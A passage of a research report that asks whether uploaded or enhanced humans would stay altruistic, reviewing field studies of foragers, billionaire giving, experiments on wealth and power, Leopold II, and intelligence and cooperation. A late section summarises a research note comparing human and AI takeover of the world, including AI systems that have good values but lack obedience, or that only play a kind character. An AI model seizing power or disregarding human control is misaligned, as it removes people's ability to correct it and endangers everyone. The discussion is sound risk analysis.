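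The different kinds of helpfulness in daily life were also mostly unrelated to each other. A man who dug the well wasn't especially likely to share his food. Gurven and Winking conclude that the situation matters more than any general tendency to be kind. A dictator game would therefore be a poor way for a company to choose a safe person to enhance, and watching candidates at home would be only slightly better. Sharing manioc doesn't predict digging a well in the same village, so it can't predict much about how someone would govern a planet.

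The games seem to work better as a measure of what a village expects. Dictator gifts differed between Tsimane villages, and people could guess the usual gift in their own village. Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008), in *Culture Sometimes Matters*, attribute the differences to these expectations rather than to lasting differences in what people think is fair. In 1999, members of one village who visited each other and shared a great deal contributed surprisingly little to a public goods game. Two years later, the village broke up after a violent quarrel. The game may have picked up a lack of trust that the anthropologists had missed, though they could only see this after the village broke up.

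### The Ik

The Ik, who live in the mountains of northeastern Uganda, have a reputation for extreme selfishness. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull stayed with them between 1964 and 1967, and in *The Mountain People* (1972) he called them "the loveless people". He described them as unfriendly, uncharitable and mean, and reported that they abandoned children. He thought their culture had made selfishness a way of surviving scarcity. He disliked the culture so much that he recommended rounding up the Ik and resettling them in groups of about ten, too far away to return, so that it would die out.

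The anthropologist Margaret Mead praised Turnbull's book, the Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on it, and the biologist Richard Dawkins used the Ik to illustrate how much human cultures can differ. If Turnbull was right, a society can make people lose nearly all concern for others, and an upload could presumably lose hers too.

Other anthropologists were more doubtful. In 1980 Robert Dirks compared behavior in famines around the world and argued that extreme hunger leaves people physically unable to cooperate. The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked among the Ik for two months in 1983, found so many mistakes in the book that he sometimes felt he was studying "an entirely different people". Few others could check the book's claims, because the area is remote and often dangerous.

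Cathryn Townsend did long fieldwork among the Ik from 2016 and saw households share food, water, beer, clothing and money every day. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and they consider sharing most important in the dry season, when their stores run out. They had also taken in a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raid them.

Townsend and colleagues also had 120 Ik adults play dictator games for about a day's wages. In the plain version, they gave away an average of 23%, compared with 35% across 17 comparable studies elsewhere. From those studies, the researchers expected a new result to fall between 19% and 52%. The Ik result is inside that range, but the range is so wide that almost any society's would be. The game shows that the Ik aren't extraordinarily selfish, and the fieldwork is better evidence that they are generous.

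Some of this generosity is strategic. One man explained that anybody who keeps his grain to himself will still run out in the hungry season, and then no one will share with him. Many Ik also believe that earth spirits bring misfortune on people who don't share. Mentioning both the spirits and the recipient's need increased gifts, but mentioning only one of them didn't clearly do so. An upload who never goes hungry and doesn't believe in spirits would have neither of those reasons to share.

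Turnbull may have accurately described what he saw. He was there during the drought and famine of 1965 and 1966, when several of the children and old people he knew died. But he mistook the behavior of starving people for their culture, and many readers then took it for human nature. Another famine struck in 1981, and Heine visited only two years later, so Ik generosity either recovers quickly or never disappears.

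The case also complicates the idea that scarcity makes people selfish. The Ik share more in an ordinary hungry season, when the person who gives this month may need help next month, and apparently stopped sharing when nobody had anything to spare. A starving person may look entirely selfish only because she has too little, like the person in the saturation example whose budget was too small. Observing people in one extreme condition is therefore a poor way to learn how they would behave in the opposite one. The Ik have never been rich, so their case is no evidence that an upload with boundless wealth would be generous.

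### Holding down would-be bosses

Mobile foragers often have no chiefs and treat one another roughly as equals. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Christopher Boehm (1993) argued that foragers and other egalitarian peoples keep their societies equal on purpose, with followers jointly dominating anyone who tries to lead too forcefully. In his view, these societies stay equal even though people tend to want power. A summary of his theory for students at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville gives the motto as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated."

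The group first teases a man who boasts, gives orders or keeps meat to himself, and ignores him if that doesn't work. In Boehm's account, the group may also move away without him or, in extreme cases, kill him.

Among the Ju/'hoansi, even a successful hunter can expect ridicule. *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022) quotes a member of the group explaining the custom to the anthropologist Richard Lee. The speaker said that a man who boasts may become proud enough to kill somebody, so the others always call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle."

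Boehm was arguing against anthropologists who explained equality mainly by circumstances, without anyone having to plan or enforce it. People who carry everything they own can't hoard much, and they can easily leave a bully. Hadza camps move every six to eight weeks, and anyone may join another camp at any time. But under either explanation, a man isn't free to dominate his companions, because they can leave him or might kill him, so the two have much the same implication for an upload.

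A more serious objection is that foraging societies differ in why they share. The Hadza fit Boehm's account well. Henrich and colleagues report that the Hadza share because they fear gossip and ostracism, and that hunters sometimes wait outside camp until dark to sneak meat home. Aché hunters, however, leave their kill at the edge of the camp and often say they caught nothing, and the same researchers report that they do this without fear of punishment. Enforcement may therefore explain why nobody rules the Hadza but not why the Aché are generous.

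Today's mobile foragers may also be unlike most foragers of the past. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* points out that many live on land that farmers didn't want, and that they have long dealt with neighbouring farmers and states. Foragers who settled down, usually beside resources that a group could defend, were often much less equal than mobile ones. So even among foragers, equality tended to weaken where somebody could control the food.

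If Boehm is right, foragers are equal because they restrain would-be rulers, so their equality is little evidence of how a ruler would act if nobody could stop him. People who depend on the uploaded dispatcher's machines can't desert her, and they can't kill her if she keeps copies. Ridicule would work only if she still cared what they thought. The Ju/'hoan hunter suggested that ridicule changes a man's heart as well as his behaviour, and an upload who had been teased out of arrogance as a child might stay modest for a while. But foragers go on teasing grown men, so they don't seem to expect the lesson to last.

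### The person or the camp

The Hadza change camps about six times a year, so researchers can test whether a person's generosity is a stable trait or depends on the camp they live in. If it depends on the camp, people who move should become more like their new neighbours in how much they give, rather than staying as generous as they were before.

The psychologist Coren Apicella and her colleagues visited Hadza camps repeatedly over several years and had people play a public goods game with sticks of honey. Some camps contributed much more than others, and people in the same camp gave similar amounts. But someone who gave a lot on one visit often didn't on a later one. The best predictor of how much a person gave was how much their current campmates gave.

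Generous Hadza do not seem to sort themselves into the same camps. The Hadza's preference for people they consider generous does influence who lives where, according to *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men*. But Apicella's team found little sign that people who had contributed similar amounts were more likely to share a camp later. The Hadza also keep only about one in five of their campmates from year to year, so a camp is unlikely to be a fixed group of generous people.

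Cooperation also varies greatly between camps of the Agta, foragers in the Philippines. Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) found in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* that people in camps with stable membership were more likely to return each other's favours, which fits the repeated-game model.

These findings suggest that copies of a generous person might not stay generous. Suppose that what someone gives, out of 100, is one fifth her own inclination and four fifths the average gift of the people around her. (The weights are invented.) If her own inclination is to give 3 and her neighbours give 40, she gives 32.6 and looks generous. If she is then surrounded only by copies of herself, each copy sees the others giving 32.6 and gives 26.7 in the first round. They give 21.9 in the second round and about 6 after ten. Their inclinations haven't changed, but they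 no longer have more generous neighbours to raise the average. Copies of someone inclined to give more than her neighbours would become more generous.

### Which people to take as typical

Some willingness to give to others seems close to universal. None of the societies in Henrich's first study behaved as though everyone cared only about money, and even the Ik turned out to share. But how much people give, to whom, and whether they do it gladly or because someone is watching all vary a great deal.

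No single society can serve as the baseline for predicting how enhanced humans would behave. The American household budgets that Barnett cites come from a society with taxes, police and supermarkets, while the Hadza share in a society where a man who hoards meat can expect to lose his friends. Averaging over many societies wouldn't solve the problem either, because people in all of them need each other.

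The differences between societies are also smaller than the differences within them. In Henrich's 2005 study, the group a person belonged to accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. Age, sex, education and relative wealth had almost no relationship with offers across the societies. A company that scanned someone from a society known for its generosity would be slightly more likely to get a generous person, but it would still have to assess that individual.

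## What people do when they gain wealth or power

If a company assessed the dispatcher before scanning her, she would still have bills to pay and a boss to please, but her upload would have neither. People who get rich or gain power over others are also free of some of these pressures.

### Promised, transferred and spent

Warren Buffett, the American investor who died on 1 December 2026, promised in 2010 to give more than 99% of his wealth to philanthropy. By Forbes's estimate, which Fortune (2026) cited in July, he had already given away 30%.

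Very rich donors often promise money years before they transfer it to a foundation, and the foundation often holds it for years before spending it. The journalist Hanson (2026) reports in *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* that Buffett gave away at least $66 billion in shares and left about $157.5 billion. Under his plan, the remaining shares go to four family foundations by the end of 2034. In 2010 he had wanted the proceeds spent within ten years after his estate was settled, but the 2034 deadline covers only the transfer. Estates can also take years to distribute money. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, died in 2018, and his estate made a $3.1 billion bequest in 2025.

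Private foundations in the United States must spend at least 5% of their assets each year to keep their tax exemption, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). Cohn's *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity* (2026) reports that the largest foundations barely exceed that minimum. A foundation that earns 7% a year and spends 5% never runs out of money, and the donor's family can keep running it for generations.

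Spending on beneficiaries is the best evidence of how an upload would behave. An upload who moved half her wealth into a foundation she controlled could still decide what happened to all of it, and she would give up even less by only promising to donate.

Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates launched the Giving Pledge in 2010 to persuade billionaires to promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) estimates that only one living couple among the 57 original American signers has given away half. Eight of the 22 American signers who have died met the target, though some estates are still paying out. The institute campaigns for higher taxes on wealth, and it presents these figures as a failure of philanthropy. It also reports that the living original signers' foundations paid out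 a median of 9.2% of their assets in 2023, nearly twice the legal minimum, which supports its case less well. About 80% of what the original signers have given went to private foundations, so adding their gifts to what the foundations later spent would count much of the money twice.

A signer can also give a great deal and still fall behind. Suppose she has $10 billion, earns 10% a year on it, and gives away 5% of her fortune at the end of every year. After fifteen years she has given $11.4 billion, more than she had when she signed. But she still has $19.4 billion, so she has given away only 37% of the total. (These returns are made up, but the 32 original signers who are still billionaires are collectively 166% richer than in 2010, after inflation.)

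### A tenth, or hardly more than the middle class

Greenblatt guessed that billionaires spend about 10% of their income on altruism. A more pessimistic claim is that they give barely a larger share than the middle class. Which claim looks right depends a lot on the denominator used to calculate the share.

| Who | What the figure compares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans, 2025 | One year's gifts to charity with disposable income | 1.7% |
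| Two thirds of the 400 richest Americans, 2023 | Lifetime giving with wealth plus that giving | Under 5% |
| The 25 biggest American givers, early 2026 | Lifetime giving with combined fortunes | 14% |
| Warren Buffett | Lifetime giving with his fortune | 30% |
| George Soros | Lifetime giving with his fortune | 76% |

The first row covers $394 billion of gifts by individuals, including the rich, according to Fore (2026) in *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard,’*. Giving USA's estimates cover only gifts to American charities, so they leave out money given to a cousin or neighbour (*charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*, 2026). The other rows come from Forbes, which scores the 400 richest Americans on their giving. Forbes counts only money already paid out, not money still in the donor's own foundation (ThinkAdvisor, 2023).

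After Forbes adopted this stricter method in 2020, the number of people with the lowest score rose from 72 to 127, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Forbes' Adjusted Rankings Reveal Swelling Fortunes, Meager Rates of Giving*.

Forbes scores giving as a share of wealth, so its scores can't be compared directly with the share of income a household gives. If the dispatcher has given $2,000 a year for twenty years and has savings and a house worth a hypothetical $150,000, she has given away $40,000 out of $190,000, or 21%. That would earn Forbes's top score, which starts at 20%, although she gives only about 3% of her pay. Ordinary people spend most of what they earn, so their gifts are large relative to the wealth they have left.

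Billionaires keep most of what they gain, so their wealth plus their giving is a rough measure of their lifetime income. It is somewhat too low because it omits taxes and living expenses, so the true share they give is lower than the score suggests. Most of the 400 richest Americans have therefore given away less than 5% of everything they ever gained. The Forbes estimate that Barnett cites, under 6% for all 400 together, is at most about three and a half times the 1.7% that Americans in general give in a year.

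Giving also varies widely around the average. ThinkAdvisor (2024) reports that a third of the 400 had given away less than 1%, while ten people had given at least 20%. A tenth is too high an estimate of what billionaires as a group have given so far, though it could prove right if their estates give what was pledged. The pessimistic claim fits many individual billionaires, some of whom give a smaller share than the average American, but it understates the group's giving because a few members give so much.

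Greenblatt's figure fits the most generous donors better. Infobae's *Quiénes son los mayores filántropos de Estados Unidos y cuánto dinero donaron* (2026) reports that the 25 biggest American givers had given $275 billion by February 2026, equal to 14% of their combined fortunes and $34 billion more than a year earlier. If their wealth grew by 16% in that time, as billionaires' wealth did in 2025, they gained about $250 billion and gave away between a tenth and a seventh of it. But Forbes picked these people because they give so much.

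Lists of the richest people have the opposite selection effect, because they drop people who give away their fortunes. Chuck Feeney gave away his whole fortune of $8 billion and stopped being a billionaire. If two people make $10 billion each, and one gives it all away while the other gives nothing, only the second stays on the list. Someone who looked only at the list would conclude that billionaires give nothing, even though the two people together gave away half of what they made.

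This may partly explain why giving doesn't obviously rise with wealth among the very rich. Buffett was the only one of the 12 richest Americans who had given away more than 10% of his fortune, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. Only 19 of the 50 largest donors of 2025 were among the 400 richest Americans (Fortune, 2026). Some fortunes may also grow faster than their owners can plan how to give them away. Musk, whose net worth passed $1 trillion in 2026, says it is very difficult to give money away in a way that really helps people. An upload who could outthink everyone would find it much easier, so if she still gave little, that difficulty wouldn't explain why.

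### Ten thousand dollars from a stranger

Rich people differ from others in many ways besides being rich, so to see what money itself does, researchers can give it to people who didn't have it before. Ryan Dwyer and colleagues studied 200 people in seven countries, from Kenya and Indonesia to Canada and the United States, who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors with almost no conditions. The researchers reported in 2023 that recipients spent, on average, over $6,400 in ways that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 in donations to charity.

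The researchers asked half the participants to share their spending decisions on Twitter and the other half to keep them private. The two groups spent similar amounts on others, although the researchers had expected publicity to make people more generous. So a wish to impress the public doesn't explain the generosity.

The $6,400 includes money spent on family and friends, so it reflects partial concern as well as impartial altruism. The 17% that went to charity is a better guide to how people treat strangers, and even that is more than five times the dispatcher's share. But it may be too high for people in general. The participants had answered an announcement on Twitter, and those in the private group still had to tell the researchers what they had bought. Participants also knew that someone had just been extremely generous to them. Finally, the money was a windfall, and people give away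 windfalls more freely than earnings, as Engel found in dictator games.

An upload's fortune might feel like a windfall to her at first, but that feeling probably wouldn't last, because people get used to having money and find reasons why they should have it. Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald compared British lottery winners before and after they won. The winners tended to move towards right-wing parties and become less egalitarian, and the larger the win, the larger the shift. Although they hadn't earned the money, having it seems to have changed their opinion of how fairly society shares out wealth. Such a change could weaken people's feeling that they owe others anything, though it isn't the same as a loss of concern for others.

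### Whether the rich behave worse

In 2012 the psychologist Paul Piff and his colleagues published seven studies in which people of higher social class behaved less ethically. In one, the researchers watched a pedestrian crossing in California. Nearly half of the most expensive cars failed to stop for a person waiting to cross, while all of the cheapest stopped. In another, students were made to feel high or low in rank by comparing themselves with people at the bottom or the top of society. They could then take sweets from a jar supposedly meant for children in a nearby laboratory, and those who felt high in rank took about twice as many as those who felt low.

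An expensive car is an unreliable sign of a rich driver. The psychologist Gregory Francis also questioned, more generally, whether the set of results was complete, because it was too successful. If each of seven studies has a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, all seven will detect it only about 3% of the time. Success in every study, despite modest samples, therefore suggests that some less successful results are missing.

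Martin Korndörfer and colleagues tested the claim in 2015 using large, representative surveys, mainly from Germany and the United States, with more than 30,000 people in some analyses. People of higher social class were more likely to give to charity and gave a larger percentage of their income. They also volunteered more and were more trustworthy in a game with a stranger. The results varied between countries and between measures of class, but none of the eight studies found that higher-class people were less helpful.

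Most of these data are self-reported, and the rich might exaggerate more. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop avoided this problem by adapting Stoop's experiment with misdelivered envelopes to compare rich and poor households in a Dutch city. Some envelopes held banknotes, and others held a payment slip that only the addressee could use.

When researchers deliberately misdelivered envelopes, some containing banknotes, rich households returned substantially more of them than poor households did. The gap mainly reflected the rich having more money, since a banknote is worth more to a poor family and people with money troubles have less attention to spare for other people's post. After allowing for both, the researchers found no difference in how much the rich and the poor cared about the addressee.

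In the notation of the $500 example, both kinds of household had about the same *c*, but *G* mattered less to the rich. An upload with unlimited wealth would have no more reason to keep a stranger's €20 than a Dutch millionaire has. But she could be tempted by something that stays scarce however rich she is, such as control over other people or over the last unclaimed star.

In another Dutch experiment, Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy asked people with at least €1 million in the bank how much of €100 they would share with someone else. When paired with someone on a low income, the millionaires gave more in the dictator game, where the recipient had no say, than in the ultimatum game, where the recipient could refuse the offer. Strategic cooperation can't explain that difference. They also gave more in the dictator game than participants in any earlier study. However, €100 meant so little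 to them that giving it away required hardly any sacrifice.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that wealth alone greatly reduces people's concern for strangers, at least up to a few million dollars. They don't suggest that it greatly increases that concern either.

### Leaders who set everyone's pay

Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues studied power directly in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). They made some participants leaders, who alone decided how much real money they and their followers would receive. A leader could choose payouts that were good for the group, or payouts that raised her own earnings but made her followers lose more than she gained.

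In the first experiment, which had 478 participants, the researchers varied leaders' power in two ways. Leaders had either one follower or three, and either a shorter or a longer list of payouts to choose from. Having more followers and having more payout options each independently made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

In the second experiment, with 240 participants, the researchers measured leaders' personalities and took hormone samples, then tracked the leaders over repeated decisions. Leaders who scored higher on honesty started out behaving better, but this didn't protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Corruption was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and a high natural level of testosterone.

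This makes a personality test a less reliable way for a company to choose a safe candidate. An honest dispatcher might still be honest in the first week after being uploaded but become less honest later. The experiment also shows that fairly ordinary people can become worse in a short time without any change to their brains. But the leaders had only a little power, over strangers, in a game whose rules explicitly offered the selfish options. People may feel less responsible for choosing an option the experimenter offers than for one they think of themselves, much as the dictators in List's experiment took money once the rules allowed it.

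### Whether power changes people or frees them

The psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003 that power disinhibits people. They argued that powerful people have many rewards available and face few threats, so they notice opportunities, act quickly and pay less attention to what others think, while people without power watch for danger and hold back. If this is right, power makes people act on impulses they would otherwise suppress, many of which are selfish.

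A rival view is that power amplifies whatever aims a person already has. In a 2001 study, Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh sorted students by whether they usually thought about other people's needs in relationships or about what they would get in return. Each student then sat in either a professor's chair or the visitor's chair and divided a set of tasks between themselves and another student, who was late. In the professor's chair, students who thought about others' needs took on more of the work, and those who thought about returns left more of it to the other student. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues similarly found in 2012 that among people who cared little about being moral, those who felt more powerful behaved more selfishly, while among people who cared a lot about it, those who felt more powerful behaved less selfishly.

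These accounts are compatible if power removes outside pressure. A kind person will become kinder when a promotion frees her from a boss who made her be stern, just as a cruel person will become crueller if his boss had made him be polite. The accounts differ over how the average person would behave without that pressure. Keltner's suggests that most people would behave somewhat worse as uploads, whereas on the amplification view, how uploads behave depends almost entirely on whom the company scans.

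Much of the evidence on wealth and power is weak, because experimenters seldom give anyone real power. They usually *prime* people instead, which means putting an idea in their minds, for example by having them write about a time when they controlled someone or by seating them in a chair that suggests authority. Such studies have replicated poorly. In one well-known experiment, people who recalled having power became worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. A project called Many Labs 3 repeated the experiment in 2016 with over 3,000 people, at 20 universities and online, and didn't find the effect. In 2015, Eva Ranehill and colleagues had 200 people adopt expansive "power poses". The poses made people feel more powerful but, contrary to an earlier and smaller study, didn't change their hormones or their willingness to take risks. Studies that prime people with money have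 also replicated poorly. A 2014 project with more than 6,000 participants found that showing people a faint picture of banknotes had no effect on how strongly they defended the existing social order.

Bendahan's result deserves more weight than the professor's chair experiment because his leaders actually controlled the money, rather than just being primed to feel powerful. But they held power for about an hour, and nobody has randomly assigned people to rule others for years.

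### One king in two countries

The case of Leopold II comes close to an experiment on the effects of power, because he ruled two countries at once and had much more power in one than in the other. He was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, under a constitution that left most decisions to ministers and parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita compares the two governments in *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007).

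During Leopold II's reign, Belgium restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote. In the Congo, his agents took hostages, burned villages and cut off hands to force people to collect rubber. Nobody had taken a census, so the number of deaths is uncertain, but many estimates run to millions. Leopold ruled both countries at the same time, so a difference in the ruler's character can't explain why their people fared so differently.

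Bueno de Mesquita argues that King Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo differently because he depended on different people for support. To keep his position in Belgium, he had to satisfy a large part of the public, while in the Congo he only had to pay a small armed force. Racism is an obvious alternative explanation, since Leopold's agents treated Africans as they would never have treated Belgians. Bueno de Mesquita answers that Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese himself, later needed few supporters and plundered the same country for three decades.

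Racism may still have made it easier for Leopold not to care. Distance may have too, since he never visited the Congo and so never saw anyone suffer for his rubber. Byrnes's account of sympathy would predict both effects.

The Belgian reforms are also poor evidence that Leopold was good in Belgium, because parliament would have passed many of them under any king. Someone who knew him only as a constitutional monarch could not have predicted what he would do in the Congo. The dispatcher has always lived under constraints like those the Belgian constitution placed on Leopold. Even in the Congo, Leopold wasn't completely unconstrained. Campaigners in Britain and America publicised the atrocities, and in 1908 Belgium took the colony away from him.

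### The people who seize power

Leopold inherited his throne, but most people who have gained absolute power had to want it and take it. In a research note for Forethought, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a person using AI to take over the world with an AI taking over on its own account. He concludes, without much confidence, that the AI takeover would probably be less bad.

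Davidson first compares a typical AI system with a randomly chosen person, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Natural selection often favored selfishness and cruelty in people, and they still often benefit from behaving badly when nobody notices. AI developers, by contrast, can watch a system constantly during training and reward only good behavior. Davidson was judging from the models of early 2025, which he found nicer, more patient and more honest than most people.

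But a person or AI that takes over the world would not be typical. Davidson thinks that someone who would do it probably has traits from the *dark triad*, psychologists' name for narcissism, manipulativeness, and psychopathy. Selection for such traits could be strong. By Byrnes's rough figure, 1% of people are sociopaths. If they are 10 times as likely as other people to seize power when they have the chance, they will make up about 9% of those who seize it, or about 50% if they are 100 times as likely.

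Ordinary careers apparently don't select so strongly for selfish people. Cameron Anderson and colleagues measured students' personalities and, more than ten years later, their power at work. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had gained no more power than others. Intimidating people helped them, but their bad relationships with colleagues held them back about as much. Byrnes's acquaintance who lied his way to the top of a research department may be an exception. But bad relationships hold such people back only because they need their colleagues' support, and a person whose machines do all the work wouldn't need it.

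Selection matters for AI as well. An AI takes over only if its developers have failed to make it safe, so a takeover suggests that its values may be bad too. Davidson also thinks people understand the range of human values much better than the range that AI systems might have. He illustrates this with overlapping curves, which this report replaces with invented numbers. In this example, the average person has a moral score of 0, the average AI has a better score of 1, scores follow a bell curve, and any person or AI scoring below −2 would seize power given the chance.

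| | Average score | Spread (standard deviation) | Share who would seize power | Average score of those who do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 2% | −2.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |
| People, if they vary more | 0 | 3 | 25% | −3.8 |

In the first two rows, the average AI is better than the average person, but an AI that takes over is worse than a person who does. The third row reverses the second comparison only by assuming that people vary as much as AI systems. Davidson leans towards thinking that the worst people are very bad, so the answer depends on the extremes, where evidence from ordinary people is weakest.

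He then objects to his own curves. Whether someone seizes power may depend less on how good their aims are than on whether they feel bound by laws and other people's rights. A person who badly wants to end malaria has a reason to take over the world, just as a person who wants palaces does. In terms of the $500 example, each will do it if the gain exceeds their *c*. So an AI that takes over might have learned good values but not obedience, and the same could be true of a human idealist.

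Davidson gives another reason for hope about human rulers. People with dark traits often hurt others to gain something, and a ruler who already has everything has less to gain. This would make a purely calculating upload less dangerous, but not one who enjoys cruelty or wants revenge, and he considers both motives more likely in a human than in an AI. He also expects humans to make more disastrous mistakes, for instance in handling threats, unless they take advice from AI.

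Several readers thought he was too hard on humans or too easy on machines. One replied that an AI with the wrong goals is much more likely than a human to kill everyone, because hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out. Even a tyrant usually wants living people to love, admire or fear him. Another reader answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. A ruler who could replace his subjects with more amusing artificial companions might do so, and a brutal one might kill nearly everyone he disliked. The first reader's best response was that a terrible regime, unlike extinction, can end.

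That response is weaker for an upload who never ages, since the deaths of rulers have ended many terrible regimes. But an upload can change her mind, and people who are still alive can benefit if she does.

Other readers questioned whether the good behaviour of AI systems would last. One thought the argument held for models that developers train mostly to imitate text and please people, but that training systems heavily on task success would probably give them different goals. Davidson had raised much the same worry, and he expects such training to favour drives like finishing on time and using resources well, which would make a poor basis for a civilisation. Another reader wondered whether an AI might only be playing a kind character, and someone replied by asking what the difference would be if it played that character in every situation. The same question applies to people who now behave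 well when others are watching.

According to another comment, any human who took over the world would have AI systems do much of the observing and deciding, and might have used them to improve his own brain. Such a ruler might be neither human nor AI in Davidson's sense, which complicates the comparison between the two.

Davidson's selection argument doesn't apply directly to the dispatcher, because a company picked her and she didn't seize anything. It would apply to her if the company had enhanced a thousand people and she had outmanoeuvred the rest. It also applies to whoever runs the company. That person may want an upload loyal to them, and would then have little use for one who was kind to everybody.

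## Whether intelligence, deliberation or moral study makes people kinder

The company's choice of person would matter less if greater intelligence or longer thought made anyone kinder. The philosopher Peter Singer suggested in 1981 how this could happen. Natural selection favoured reasoning because it helped people survive, but someone who can reason can also ask why her own welfare should count for more than a stranger's. Altruism could then spread as a side effect, as long as people gained more from intelligence than they lost by being altruistic.

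A more intelligent person is better at getting what she already wants. If intelligent people treat others well, they may care more about others, or they may just see more clearly that doing so benefits them.

### Better players of a repeated game

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave university students a reasoning test and, two days later, separated the high scorers from the low scorers without telling them why. Within each group, students played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. After every round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, and when a game ended, students started a new one with someone else.

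The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring groups.

Proto and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to mistakes. Two cooperating players earned 48 units each per round. A player who cheated got 50 in that round, but if the partner then stopped cooperating, both got 25 in each later round. Low-scoring students were more likely to cheat a partner who had just cooperated, gaining 2 units and risking 23 a round from then on. The researchers compare this to *goal neglect*, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it.

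Small differences in error rates add up. Suppose that a single slip by either player ends the cooperation. If each player slips in 2% of rounds, a pair gets through a typical game of four rounds without a slip about 85% of the time. If each slips in 15% of rounds, the figure is 27%. (Both error rates are invented.)

Nothing in the results suggests that the high scorers were kinder. When the researchers asked students whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers. High scorers were also at least as quick to stop cooperating with a partner who cheated. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, raised cooperation only for a while.

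The researchers also cut the chance of another round to 50%. Apart from one unusual session, both groups then cooperated at similarly low rates. A strategic player has good reason to be more cautious in shorter games. If each partner either always cheats or cooperates until someone cheats, then with these payoffs and a 75% chance of another round, cooperating is the better choice when at least 16% of partners are cooperators. At a 50% chance, that threshold rises to 38%. Someone who cooperated for her partner's sake would have less reason to stop just because the game was likely to end sooner.

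A close replication, *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner’s dilemma games* (2025), again found that intelligence didn't predict whether people cooperated in the first round. More intelligent players were more likely to make their cooperation depend on their partner's and made fewer errors.

The students in the original experiment didn't know their partners' scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that cooperation fell when players did know. The more intelligent players put less trust in less able partners. They also tried to force their preferred outcome in one version of a different game, where two players gain by coordinating but prefer different outcomes. The dispatcher's upload would know that she was more intelligent than everyone she dealt with.

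### Giving when there is no next round

A player in a one-shot game can't gain by keeping a partner's goodwill, so these games are a better test of motive, but their results conflict. Elinder and Erixson (2023) listed nine laboratory studies of intelligence and giving in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, an earlier version of their research. Four found that more intelligent people gave less, three found that they gave more, and two found no link. Results can also conflict within one experiment. *Social preferences and cognitive reflection* reported that students with better scores on a mathematics test were more generous in the dictator game, but students with better grades were more selfish.

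In *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) expected intelligent people to defect more because they would better understand how unusual the situation was. Evolution hasn't prepared people for a partner they will never see or hear from again. Cosmides and Tooby similarly argue that generosity is insurance in case people meet again.

In 2014, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues looked for people who behaved like the selfish agents in economics textbooks. Of 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs, 31 (7%) kept all the money in every game. These people had high IQs and tended to think before deciding. High intelligence clearly didn't prevent them from being selfish, though such a small group doesn't show that most intelligent people are selfish.

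In records of ordinary life, more intelligent people tend to do more that benefits others. Elinder and Erixson (2025) matched 1.2 million Swedes' scores on a military intelligence test to official records of what they did decades later. Nearly all were men who took the test at 18 or 19. With each additional standard deviation of intelligence, or about 15 IQ points, they were 40% more likely to have given to charity and 31% more likely to have voted, according to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025).

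The 40% increase is from about 17% of men donating to about 24%. A man counted as a donor if he had made even a single gift of 200 kronor, about $20, in four years, so being a donor is weak evidence of whether he would give away a fortune.

Clever children also tend to have clever parents, who may teach them to give. To allow for this, Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of male twins. Within pairs, a twin whose intelligence was one standard deviation higher was 26% more likely to give, so family background probably explains only part of the original link. *Learning to give*, which compares siblings in Wisconsin, likewise finds that both genes and family background contribute to the link between education and helping others.

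One explanation for the remaining link between intelligence and giving is that intelligent people find it easier to give because they can more readily earn the money back, and they can use gifts to advertise that ability. An upload could replace the money more easily than anyone, but she would have no need to impress others.

Surveys of people's values have mixed results. Among 581 of the Swedish men, those with higher scores described themselves as somewhat more altruistic. But Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates found in two large British samples that people with higher cognitive ability endorsed moral values less strongly, according to PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*. Both results could be true if intelligent people give a little more but feel less bound by moral rules. In the $500 example, such a person would have a larger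 altruistic share and a smaller *c*, like the idealist who would take over the world to end malaria.

### Intelligence and the dark traits

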